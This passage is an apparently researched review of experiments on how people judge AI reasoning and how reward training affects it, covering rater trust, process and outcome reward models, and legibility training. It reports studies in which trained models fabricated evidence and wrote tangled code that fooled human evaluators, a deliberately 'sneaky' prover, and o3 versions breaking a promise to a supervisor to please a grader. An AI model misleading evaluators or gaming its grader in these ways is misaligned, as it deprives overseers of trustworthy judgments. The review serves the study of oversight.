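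A single sentence about confidence had at least as much influence as flaws in the reasoning. Participants accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning ended with a statement of certainty, 91% when it had no such statement and 84% when it ended with an expression of doubt. The difference between certainty and doubt was 12 points, compared with 8 points between sound and flawed reasoning, although the added sentence contained no information about the question.

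Tone affected acceptance in this experiment but not agreement in the moral experiment, perhaps because the manipulations differed. Sun and colleagues had the model describe its own certainty, and every participant saw all three versions and could compare them. In the moral experiment, each participant saw one explanation with some of the wording changed. Most people also already have views about right and wrong, which may have made tone matter less.

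The layout of the reasoning can also mislead people. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested 50 participants on arithmetic, factual and logic problems, using 42 solutions that each contained one planted error. It compared six formats, including a bare answer, plain step-by-step text, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller problems. Participants preferred the plans and the smaller problems, but they found errors better with plain steps. In the formats they preferred, they also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often, and they showed high trust and little willingness to check. Raters who choose by preference could therefore push a policy towards formats that make its mistakes harder to find.

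### Whether seeing the reasoning helps people judge answers

Other experiments left the reasoning as the model wrote it and tested whether showing it helped. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, chosen to be too hard for them to solve. The participants, in five groups of about 25, each judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for every correct judgment.

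| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning and one-sided arguments both increased acceptance whether or not the answer was correct. The results support this for one-sided arguments, but full reasoning increased acceptance only of correct answers. Arguments on both sides helped people most in rejecting wrong answers, so Palod and colleagues recommend them. The evidence is limited, though, because each percentage is based on about 100 judgments. The standard error of the difference between two groups is therefore about 7 percentage points, roughly the size of the improvement from 54.2% to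 46.9%.

Participants relied heavily on their impression of the reasoning. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, but only 35.6% when they said it hadn't. Their judgments were less accurate when they said it had helped (55.8% correct, compared with 66.7%). *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports something similar among people who reviewed the work of AI agents that operate a computer. Six participants said they had accepted a wrong result because the process seemed reasonable.

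Reasoning can persuade people even when they know what is missing from it. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an experiment in which 752 participants acted as hiring managers. They saw candidates' ratings for education, experience and personality fit, while the AI was given only the first two. Personality fit counted most towards the correct decision, and the researchers told participants that the AI didn't have that rating. Participants decided on their own first, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again.

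Participants' final decisions matched the AI's 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw a short version and 81.7% when they saw a long one. Seeing the reasoning made people more willing to follow the AI even though the reasoning had a known omission. Knowing the candidates' personality fit improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, but by only 15.0 points with the long version. The harm depended on the omission. When participants had no more information than the AI, the AI was the better judge, and the extra trust made them slightly more accurate.

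*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people solved problems with an AI's help rather than how often they accepted its answers. The 559 participants were given ten logic problems in the style of the American law school admission test, and the AI answered five of them correctly. Participants who saw only the AI's answers solved 6.18 problems on average, and those who also saw a summary of its reasoning solved 6.11. Those who saw the full reasoning solved 5.46, about half a standard deviation below the answer-only group. Yet the summary and the full reasoning both raised trust, from 3.61 to about 3.8 on a five-point scale.

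Copying every answer would have given a score of 5, so the lower score in the full-reasoning group is consistent with heavier copying. In written comments, 35.3% of that group described using the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% of the summary group. But the full reasoning came from gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5, which the other groups used, provides only summaries. The full-reasoning group also had to press a button to see the final answer. Fernandes and colleagues chose problems on which the two models scored equally, but their experiment still can't separate the effect of length from the effects of the model and the button.

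### Why the results differ

Differences in what readers could check explain much of the apparent disagreement. In the Miami example, the false step conflicted with something participants already knew. In the moral experiment, participants could see a contradiction in the explanation itself, but to catch an omission they had to work out what was missing. The graduates given entrance-exam problems usually couldn't test a step independently, so they had to rely mostly on whether the argument seemed convincing. When shown no explanation, those who said they knew the answer to a problem judged the AI correctly 80.0% of the time, compared with 46.7% for those who said they couldn't solve it.

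The experiments also measured different things. Removing the reasoning from a response tests whether people find reasoning persuasive, whereas making it flawed tests whether they can tell good reasoning from bad. People can be persuaded by reasoning and still notice its flaws, rating a response higher for any reasoning but by less when the reasoning contains an obvious mistake. The share of wrong answers matters too, because trusting the AI did participants no harm in the factual experiment but led to mistakes when half the answers were wrong.

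The same raters could therefore give a reward model good labels for easy problems and poor ones for hard problems. On school arithmetic, their ratings should reflect the reasoning fairly well if they read it. On a long proof they couldn't have written, their ratings are more likely to reflect how convincing it sounds, even if they read every line.

### Recognising which steps the model used

Readers who can follow an argument may still be wrong about how the model produced it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with 80 people and 50 multiple-choice questions about a model's reasoning on school arithmetic problems. For each question, participants saw one marked sentence in the reasoning and chose which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would lead the model to write something different from the marked sentence.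 The researchers found the correct answers by deleting earlier sentences one at a time and having the model write the marked sentence again.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. The most popular choice was correct on only 40% of the questions. Taking longer didn't help. Accuracy was 37.8% on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 but 20.9% on reasoning by Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing.

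One question shows why the task was so hard. In a problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was a filler sentence in which the model proposed to go through the problem step by step, although an earlier sentence that gave the distance looks like the obvious choice. Deleting that earlier sentence made no real difference, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the problem.

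People may still be able to recognise sound reasoning. Removing a filler phrase can change what a model writes next without making any step more or less correct, and a rater can confirm that a sprint is 60 metres by looking at the problem. But the experiment does show a limit on what ratings can reward, because a careful rater can reward text that works as an argument but can't reliably tell from reading it which parts the model depended on.

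## Raters with little time and models trained to win their approval

In the experiments on readers, researchers either planted the flaws or used a model's output unaltered. Training on ratings adds another risk, because a policy learns to produce more of whatever scores well. If raters overlook well-hidden mistakes, the policy may learn to hide its mistakes well.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people get worse at judging a model after the model is trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Their models are small and old by today's standards, and a later re-analysis found serious problems in the set-up, but few other experiments have followed a reward all the way to its effect on human judges.

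### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues reduced the options to two, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose an option and then argue for it. The argument was therefore a justification rather than reasoning towards an answer, but raters could use it as they would use reasoning.

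For the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic puzzles from the APPS dataset. Each puzzle came with an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

The researchers used three rewards, and only two of them were reward models trained on human judgments.

| Reward | Source of the labels | What it scored |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | People who judged arguments for an earlier study, with no time limit | Question, both options, the model's answer and argument |
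| Reading, general | Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies | The same |
| Programming | Automatic tests | Whether the program passed the two easiest tests |

The researchers designed the programming reward to imitate human raters. In a pilot study, people checking a program wrote 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing two simple tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's verdicts.

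To measure the effect on people, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts. They rated their confidence that each output was correct, and any rating above 50% counted as approval.

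### More approval without more correct answers

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their outputs more often and made more mistakes.

| Reward | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
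| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the increases in wrongly approved outputs as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points (65.1 − 41.0 and 47.9 − 29.6). In relative terms, both rates rose by about 60%. Readers judging the model trained on the task-specific reward did worse than chance.

The last column is the most informative about reasoning because it covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had two options, so the model chose the same wrong answer both times. The readers were therefore judging different arguments for the same answer, and the increase from 41.0% to 65.1% must have come from the arguments.

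Carelessness is unlikely to explain the extra mistakes. Wen and colleagues had already dropped applicants who agreed blindly with the model or checked programs sloppily. The readers used their full three minutes with both versions of the model, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the reward, between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more mistakes with the trained model, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people.

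### How the arguments and programs changed

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and an argument might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their fallacies were harder to spot. In an argument about open-access journals, the trained model included economic statistics that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. The evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

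The trained model's incorrect programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the earlier model's typically failed the first. In one pair, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full test set and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, yet the evaluator recognized only the earlier model's program as incorrect. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, which made evaluators rely on tests instead of following the logic. It made fewer of the errors that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

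### Short time, limited expertise or a bad reward

Reading a 5,000-token passage in full would take perhaps a quarter of an hour, and the raters had three minutes. But the limit was the same before and after training, so it can't explain the increase by itself. More time might have made the increase smaller. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or compare experts with novices, so we can't tell from their results how much more time or more expertise would help. In the task-specific case, the reading model was trained on labels from people who had no time limit, so its behavior didn't come from hurried rating.

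To test the effect of the reward, the researchers trained further models to give truly correct answers and had people judge answers to a sample of 160 questions. These models became more accurate, and people's approval of wrong answers rose much less than with the original rewards. How much reinforcement learning misleads people therefore depends on what it rewards. But the reading model's arguments remained unconvincing and often left readers unsure, so rewarding correct answers hadn't taught it to explain them.

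Wen and colleagues attribute the problem to human weaknesses that carry over into the reward. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll offer a more mundane explanation. They had planned to build on the experiment, but found that the reading model answered "B" 88.5% of the time even before reinforcement learning, so they searched the code for the cause.

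According to the full account on ICLR Blogposts, neither reward model for the reading task saw the passage, and the policy saw only its opening, fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o compared the shortened passages with the full ones and judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer. A policy can't learn to answer correctly without that information, and a reward model that has never seen the passage can score an argument only on how it sounds.

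The lead author replied that the passages were left out deliberately, since human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help with checking arguments, and that the paper never mentions the restriction.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passages. They switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed at about 50%.

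Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result entirely to the missing information, which is more than their evidence shows. When they kept the new model and the reasoning but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The new model, the reasoning or both must therefore have mattered too. Chandna and colleagues also count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls while the reward rises, but Wen and colleagues were worried about a weaker effect, in which approval rises while accuracy stays the same.

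The re-analysis covers one of the three rewards and includes no human judges, so we don't know whether people would have accepted the arguments for the 28% of answers that were still wrong. The re-analysis also raises a smaller doubt about the programming task, where the set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense code, but it seems less likely to explain why wrong programs passed evaluators' tests, since the reward itself favored passing easy tests.

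The original experiment is good evidence that a reward computed without access to an argument's source will favour arguments that fool people in a hurry, but weak evidence that ordinary training on human ratings does the same. The difference between the two cases depends largely on whether the raters and the reward model can see the source.

### What ordinary raters overlook

Raters can also neglect errors even when they have all the information they need. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to give responses an overall score from 1 to 5, and another group to mark whether each contained any of ten kinds of error. The 900 responses included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

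The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistency (misrepresenting information in the request) had much smaller effects. When the researchers slipped in a response to a different prompt, the crowdworkers rated it lower more than 97% of the time, so they weren't choosing at random. They apparently noticed obvious problems but gave less weight to errors that took effort to check.

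Some of the difference may be statistical, because unreliable marking makes an error's estimated effect look smaller than it is. Crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals).

Asking about specific errors didn't fully solve the problem. Crowdworkers marked the responses to the wrong prompt as less factual, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. Their poor overall impression of these responses seems to have affected their judgment of the facts.

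Hosking and colleagues varied the assertiveness of a model's responses by adding hidden instructions to the prompts. One told the model to respond cautiously and uncertainly, as if it didn't know the topic, and another told it to respond with authority. The researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error to estimate the true rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors and inconsistencies, especially in assertive responses. They reported more factual errors in the cautious responses than in those written without added instructions, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious ones.

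Besides changing the tone, the instruction to be cautious tended to make responses shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. It also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the main comparison leaves refusals out. The researchers knew what they were testing when they checked the responses themselves, and they acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. Still, crowdworkers and researchers judged the same text, so differences in length can't easily explain why the crowdworkers' mistakes depended on tone.

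Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. That could mean that people reward confidence, that better responses sound more confident, or both. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses received similar quality scores. This is preliminary evidence that training exploits the link, but the models differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method.

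### Training solutions to be easy to check

Training can also make a model's solutions easier to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school arithmetic without this aim, rewarding only correct final answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

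Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They judged the trained model's solutions more slowly and less accurately than the original model's, especially on problems the model couldn't solve reliably. They made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's 2024 research summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs*.

The scoring may exaggerate the decline slightly. The researchers instructed contractors to judge the whole solution but classified solutions by their final answers, so a contractor who rejected a correct answer because its reasoning was bad would apparently be counted as wrong.

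The remedy was a game between a large model that writes solutions, the prover, and a much smaller one that scores them, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned from pairs of solutions to score those with right answers above those with wrong ones, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
2. The prover practised two roles. In the helpful role it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing, and in the sneaky role for convincing solutions with wrong answers.

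The new solutions then joined the verifier's training data for the next round. In the version that worked best, the prover's reward depended on how far a solution scored above the average for its batch. If a solution scored 1.2 above average, the helpful prover received +1.2 for a right answer and −1.2 for a wrong one, and the sneaky prover received the reverse. Any solution that scored below average received −1, whether its answer was right or wrong.

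The verifier is an outcome reward model, but the sneaky prover keeps supplying wrong solutions that look right, so surface features become less useful for predicting whether the answer is correct. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training a very small classifier to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. It did so almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but little better than chance in the last. Labels on answers can apparently teach a reward model to respond to the steps if the training data contain enough wrong solutions that can't be recognised by their style.

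The helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to check. Over successive rounds, contractors judged them faster and more accurately, and by the end they did about as well as with the original model's solutions. The main study collected nearly 16,000 judgments from 75 contractors, four of whom the researchers excluded for doing no better than chance.

The sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to judge as training continued, but this result comes from a weaker pilot study. Its ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected them. The pilot also tested a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier, with no separate roles and no check on the answer, a setup closer to ordinary training on a reward model. Training this prover did not significantly improve people's accuracy.

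These results can be reconciled with those of Wen and colleagues, who found that training on true correctness misled people less than training on imitations of human approval. A model rewarded only for correct answers has no incentive to be persuasive or clear. Raters may approve fewer of its mistakes because its explanations leave them unsure.

### The cost in accuracy

OpenAI reports that the game made solutions legible but raised accuracy only about half as much as rewarding correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall the legibility tax. They suspected that they had overestimated it because they used the same text as both the model's working and its explanation to a reader, and they suggested having a second model rewrite the solution.

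In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the earlier loss in accuracy at 20 percentage points, with 60% for the legible model and 80% for the one trained only to be correct. To reduce this loss, they trained a solver to get the right answer, then a translator to turn its solution into a form that a small verifier can check, keeping the same final answer. The solver got 57.0% of school arithmetic problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. Their own version of the original game got only 22.3%.

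The tax almost disappeared, but Kim and Lee didn't have people judge the solutions, so they haven't shown that the translations are easier for humans to check. They also note that their version of the original game may have done badly partly because its prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. And the translator only has to preserve the answer, so its steps could be sound and easy to follow without resembling the steps the solver took.

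Both experiments used school arithmetic with known answers. A contractor with 45 seconds can check a few multiplications, but no one has tested whether the method helps with long proofs or with questions that have no agreed answer.

### Siding with the grader as training proceeds

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models not only repeat what scored well but also learn to act on beliefs about what their grader wants. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

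The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
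|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents about the grader therefore made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. Højmark and colleagues found a similar but less uniform trend across 14 coding evaluations, using harmless style choices such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leaders, with no grader involved, the model's preference between the two changed comparatively little over training.

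A model like this might write sound reasoning only where it predicted the grader would check it. Højmark and colleagues didn't test that. The grader in their documents was also an automatic program rather than a person, so it remains open whether training on human ratings would make a model put the rater's preferences first in the same way.

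## School arithmetic: labels on answers compared with labels on steps

Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to accept or reject a whole solution. Two years earlier, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind gave raters the much easier job of looking for the first wrong step in a short arithmetic solution, with a correct solution beside it. The researchers could therefore compare a reward model trained on fairly careful step labels with one trained only on whether the answer was right.

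### One solution, two sets of labels

The experiment used 7,118 GSM8K problems for training and 1,319 for testing, all with whole-number answers. The policies and reward models were all versions of one 70-billion-parameter language model.

The policy wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled each solution by comparing its final answer with the correct one. The outcome reward model learned to predict that label after every step, so its score partway through a solution estimates the chance that the solution will end in the right answer.

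To label steps, raters read the problem, the GSM8K reference solution and the policy's solution, then marked the first step in the policy's solution that was a major mistake, if there was one. A step was a major mistake if it contained an incorrect statement, or if the solution could no longer succeed without undoing that step. Steps before the marked one counted as correct, and the marked step and all later steps counted as incorrect. The process reward model learned to predict whether all the steps so far were correct.

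The two methods label the garbled solution to the mask problem very differently, assuming that the rater marks its second step:

| Step | Answer label | Step label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | 1 | 1 |
| Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", there are two days in a day, and 6 × 2 = 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Final answer: 12 | 1 | 0 |

The policy that wrote this solution had learned by imitating its own solutions that reached the right answer. That kind of training counts this solution as a success.

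Step labels were expensive, so the raters labelled only three solutions per problem, and only for problems where the policy's most common answer was wrong. After removing unreliable raters and ambiguous problems, the researchers had 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels. Automatic answer labels covered 96 solutions to each training problem, or about 680,000 in total. Lightman and colleagues later collected far more step labels for PRM800K.

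Because the human dataset was so small, the researchers made the process reward model by adjusting the finished outcome reward model instead of training one from scratch. This is part of why the two models are alike, and it means the experiment can't show what a model would have learned from the step labels alone.

### Choosing solutions and training on them

Uesato and colleagues started the policy either from the language model with five worked examples in its prompt or from the same model after training on the human-written solutions in GSM8K. They count this training as feedback on the process because the model learns to imitate every step.

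At test time, the policy generated 96 solutions to each problem. Without a reward model, the researchers took the most common answer and picked a random solution that gave it. With a reward model, they added up the scores of the solutions that gave each answer, took the answer with the highest total, and picked its highest-scoring solution. For example, if three solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two give the answer 10 and score 0.8 and 0.7, the totals are 1.8 and 1.5. The researchers would choose 12 and pick the solution that scored 0.9.

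The researchers then trained the policies further with five rounds of expert iteration. In each round, a policy writes many solutions, a selection rule keeps the good ones, and the policy learns to imitate them. They tried three selection rules. The first kept solutions with the right answer and used no reward model. The second kept the solution that the outcome reward model scored highest. The third built a solution one step at a time, generating 96 candidates for each step and keeping the one that the process reward model scored highest.

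### Similar answers, different reasoning

To measure trace error, raters checked 200 solutions with right answers from each of ten models. Two raters checked each solution, and the main figure in the last column below is the average of their results. For the lower end of the range, a solution counts as flawed only if both raters reported an error. For the upper end, it counts if at least one did.

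| Starting point | Further training on | Selection by | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | Right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Prompt with examples | Right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Prompt with examples | Outcome reward model's score | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Human-written solutions | None | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
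| Human-written solutions | None | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human-written solutions | None | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Human-written solutions | Right answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |
| Human-written solutions | Right answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model's score | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
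| Human-written solutions | Process reward model's score | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Without a reward model, training on right answers gave a final-answer error rate of 23.5%, close to the 22.3% from training on human-written solutions. It also needed far less human input, between one and four tokens per problem instead of hundreds. But the reasoning was worse, with a trace error of 19.8% compared with 11.4%.

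The paper's summary gives three figures for trace error: 12.4% after training directly on right answers, 5.5% after training on the outcome reward model's score, and 3.8% with the process reward model. The first two can be compared fairly because both policies began with a prompt and used an outcome reward model for the final selection. The 3.8% isn't comparable with either because that policy had already learned from human-written solutions.

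Among policies that had learned from human-written solutions, trace error was 3.7% after further training on right answers, 3.4% with the outcome reward model's score and 3.8% with the process reward model's. With 200 solutions per model, these differences are not meaningful. Before any further training, using a reward model to choose among the policy's solutions had already reduced trace error to 4.4% or 3.5%, depending on the reward model, and further training barely improved on that. The experiment gives little reason to think that the human step labels improved on answer labels. Imitating good reasoning clearly helped, as did using a reward model to choose between solutions.

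Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found that the starting point also matters in newer models. They trained a small Qwen model on 40 kinds of reasoning task, rewarding only correct answers, and measured how much its answers changed when they cut its reasoning short. On 19 of the tasks, the answers came to depend less on the reasoning. A little training on high-quality reasoning beforehand raised that dependence substantially, and it kept rising during the answer-only training. A model can depend on wrong reasoning, so this doesn't measure soundness, but in both experiments a model that began with good examples kept better reasoning when only its answers were rewarded.

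### Why a model trained on answers might score steps

Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's predictions agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the answer labels it was trained to predict (77%).

Uesato and colleagues suspect that checking steps was simply easier to learn. To tell whether 12 is the right answer without using the written steps, the reward model would have to solve the mask problem itself. Noticing that 6 × 2 isn't 14, or that a sentence makes no sense, takes much less work and predicts the answer label nearly as well.

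A reward model could also agree better with the step labels than with the answer labels merely because it can't predict a wrong answer before it appears. Suppose a solution has four steps, the last of which gives the answer, and the mistake comes in the third. The step labels are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the answer labels are 0, 0, 0, 0. A reward model that ignores the reasoning but can recognise a wrong answer would pass the first three steps, because most solutions succeed, and fail the last. Its scores would match three of the four step labels but only one of the answer labels.

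Uesato and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the last step, which removes this problem. At that point the reward model has the whole solution as input, and the two labels differ only if the answer is right but the reasoning is flawed. The outcome reward model's predictions still matched the step labels more often than the answer labels. It must therefore have marked more than half of these flawed solutions as incorrect, even though their answer labels were all 1.

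This shows that the duller explanation is not the full account, but the test has two weaknesses. A reward model that rejected every solution would also pass, because the step labels reject every solution that the answer labels reject, plus a few more. The raters' solutions apparently came from problems that the policy usually got wrong, where a general tendency to give low scores would often be justified. The test also uses very few cases, since only the lucky guesses count and the validation set had only 162 solutions in total.

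The selection results are better evidence. Both selection methods choose an answer first and then pick a solution that reaches it, so only the reasoning can affect which solution is picked. Picking the solution that the outcome reward model scored highest, instead of a random one, reduced trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. The two methods sometimes chose different answers, so the raters didn't check exactly the same problems. But selection with the reward model got more problems right, and the extra ones were presumably harder, which should have raised its trace error if anything.

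The outcome reward model was therefore responding to something in the reasoning that correlates with soundness. It may have been responding to the arithmetic, or to cruder signs such as garbled sentences or repetition, which also tend to come before wrong answers.

The outcome reward model's scores for unfinished solutions may have been less reliable than the process reward model's. In early experiments, the researchers used each model to choose the best next step at test time instead of the best whole solution. Final-answer error rose by about 1 percentage point with the process reward model and 3 points with the outcome reward model. But when the first author looked through the failures, most seemed to come from a lack of variety in the candidate steps, which often all contained the same mistake.

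### When answer labels fail to teach step-checking

Later work suggests that the 2022 result does not always hold. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) shows two solutions on which an outcome reward model's scores fluctuated with little relation to which steps were correct. These examples are weak evidence because they were chosen to show the advantages of a rival method, but there are larger tests.

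*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step, if any. A scorer must find that step or report that there is none. Its score, out of 100, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tests two earlier methods that derive step scores from answer labels on this benchmark. Even with 197,000 labelled solutions, the methods scored only 45.3 and 41.5.

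On the GSM8K part of the test, the two methods scored 63.6 and 56.8, not far below the 68.2 of a reward model trained on human step labels. On Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems, they scored about 34, while the model trained on step labels scored 44.3. The comparison is loose because the reward models had different base models, but it fits the idea that reward models learn to check steps from answer labels best on easy arithmetic.

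Fan and colleagues did much better with a scorer that writes an analysis before labeling each step and then judging the final answer. Training rewards it only for judging the final answer correctly. After training on 3,200 solutions with answer labels, its score on ProcessBench rose from 60.3 to 85.2. The written analysis seems essential. In a test with a related model, training raised the score by 13.9 points with the analysis and by 0.7 points without it.

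They also derive a lower limit on how much such an analysis must contain about the steps:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information that the written analysis (Z) carries about which steps are correct (Y). On the right, H(D | R) is the scorer's uncertainty about whether the solution succeeds (D) after reading the solution but before writing anything. H_b(P_e) is a penalty for wrong verdicts, where P_e is the error rate. H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about success that would remain if the scorer knew which steps were correct.

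Suppose a solution is equally likely to succeed or fail before it is scored, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and 5% of the scorer's verdicts are wrong, which is a deduction of 0.29 bits. In arithmetic, knowing which steps are correct nearly determines whether the answer is correct, so suppose it leaves only 0.10 bits of uncertainty. The analysis must then contain at least 1 − 0.29 − 0.10 = 0.61 bits about the steps. If a shortcut reduced the initial uncertainty to 0.5 bits, this minimum would fall to 0.11 bits. It would also fall to 0.11 bits without a shortcut if knowing which steps are correct left 0.60 bits of uncertainty about the outcome instead of 0.10.

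The 2022 reward model wrote no analysis, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to it, but the conditions are similar to those Uesato and colleagues suggested. Fan and colleagues also saw training go wrong in one model, which quickly became better at judging answers while its ability to find wrong steps peaked early and then declined. They suspect it had learned a shortcut.

### How much the raters disagreed

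To become raters in the arithmetic experiment, candidates had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four test solutions, and only 21 of 91 were accepted. The researchers later removed four of the 21 for agreeing with other raters less than 75% of the time.

On the training data, the remaining raters agreed about the first wrong step 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. These figures slightly overstate agreement because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which raters to remove. On the solutions used to measure trace error, raters agreed 87% of the time on whether the reasoning was correct throughout, but kappa was only 0.34. Those two figures imply that raters would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Chance agreement was this high because most of the solutions were sound, so a rater who approved nearly everything would usually agree with the others.

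Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the final answer is right. A solution with a wrong answer usually contains a clear mistake, but when the answer is right, it can be hard to tell whether a step is wrong. This is a problem for the whole subject, because solutions with right answers are the ones where step labels should add information that answer labels don't.

The researchers give five randomly chosen examples of solutions with reported errors, and some of the errors are clear. In one, a boat takes on 2 litres of water for every 10 feet it travels and has 80 feet to go. The model calculated that it would take on 1.6 litres, then gave the correct answer of 16. In another, the model added up a baker's sales as 55 crates instead of 65 and subtracted them from a target of 120. It then mistook the result, 65, for the number sold and subtracted again, which gave the correct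 shortfall of 55. In a third, a rater rejected the solution because of a blank line before the answer, though the researchers themselves would have accepted it.

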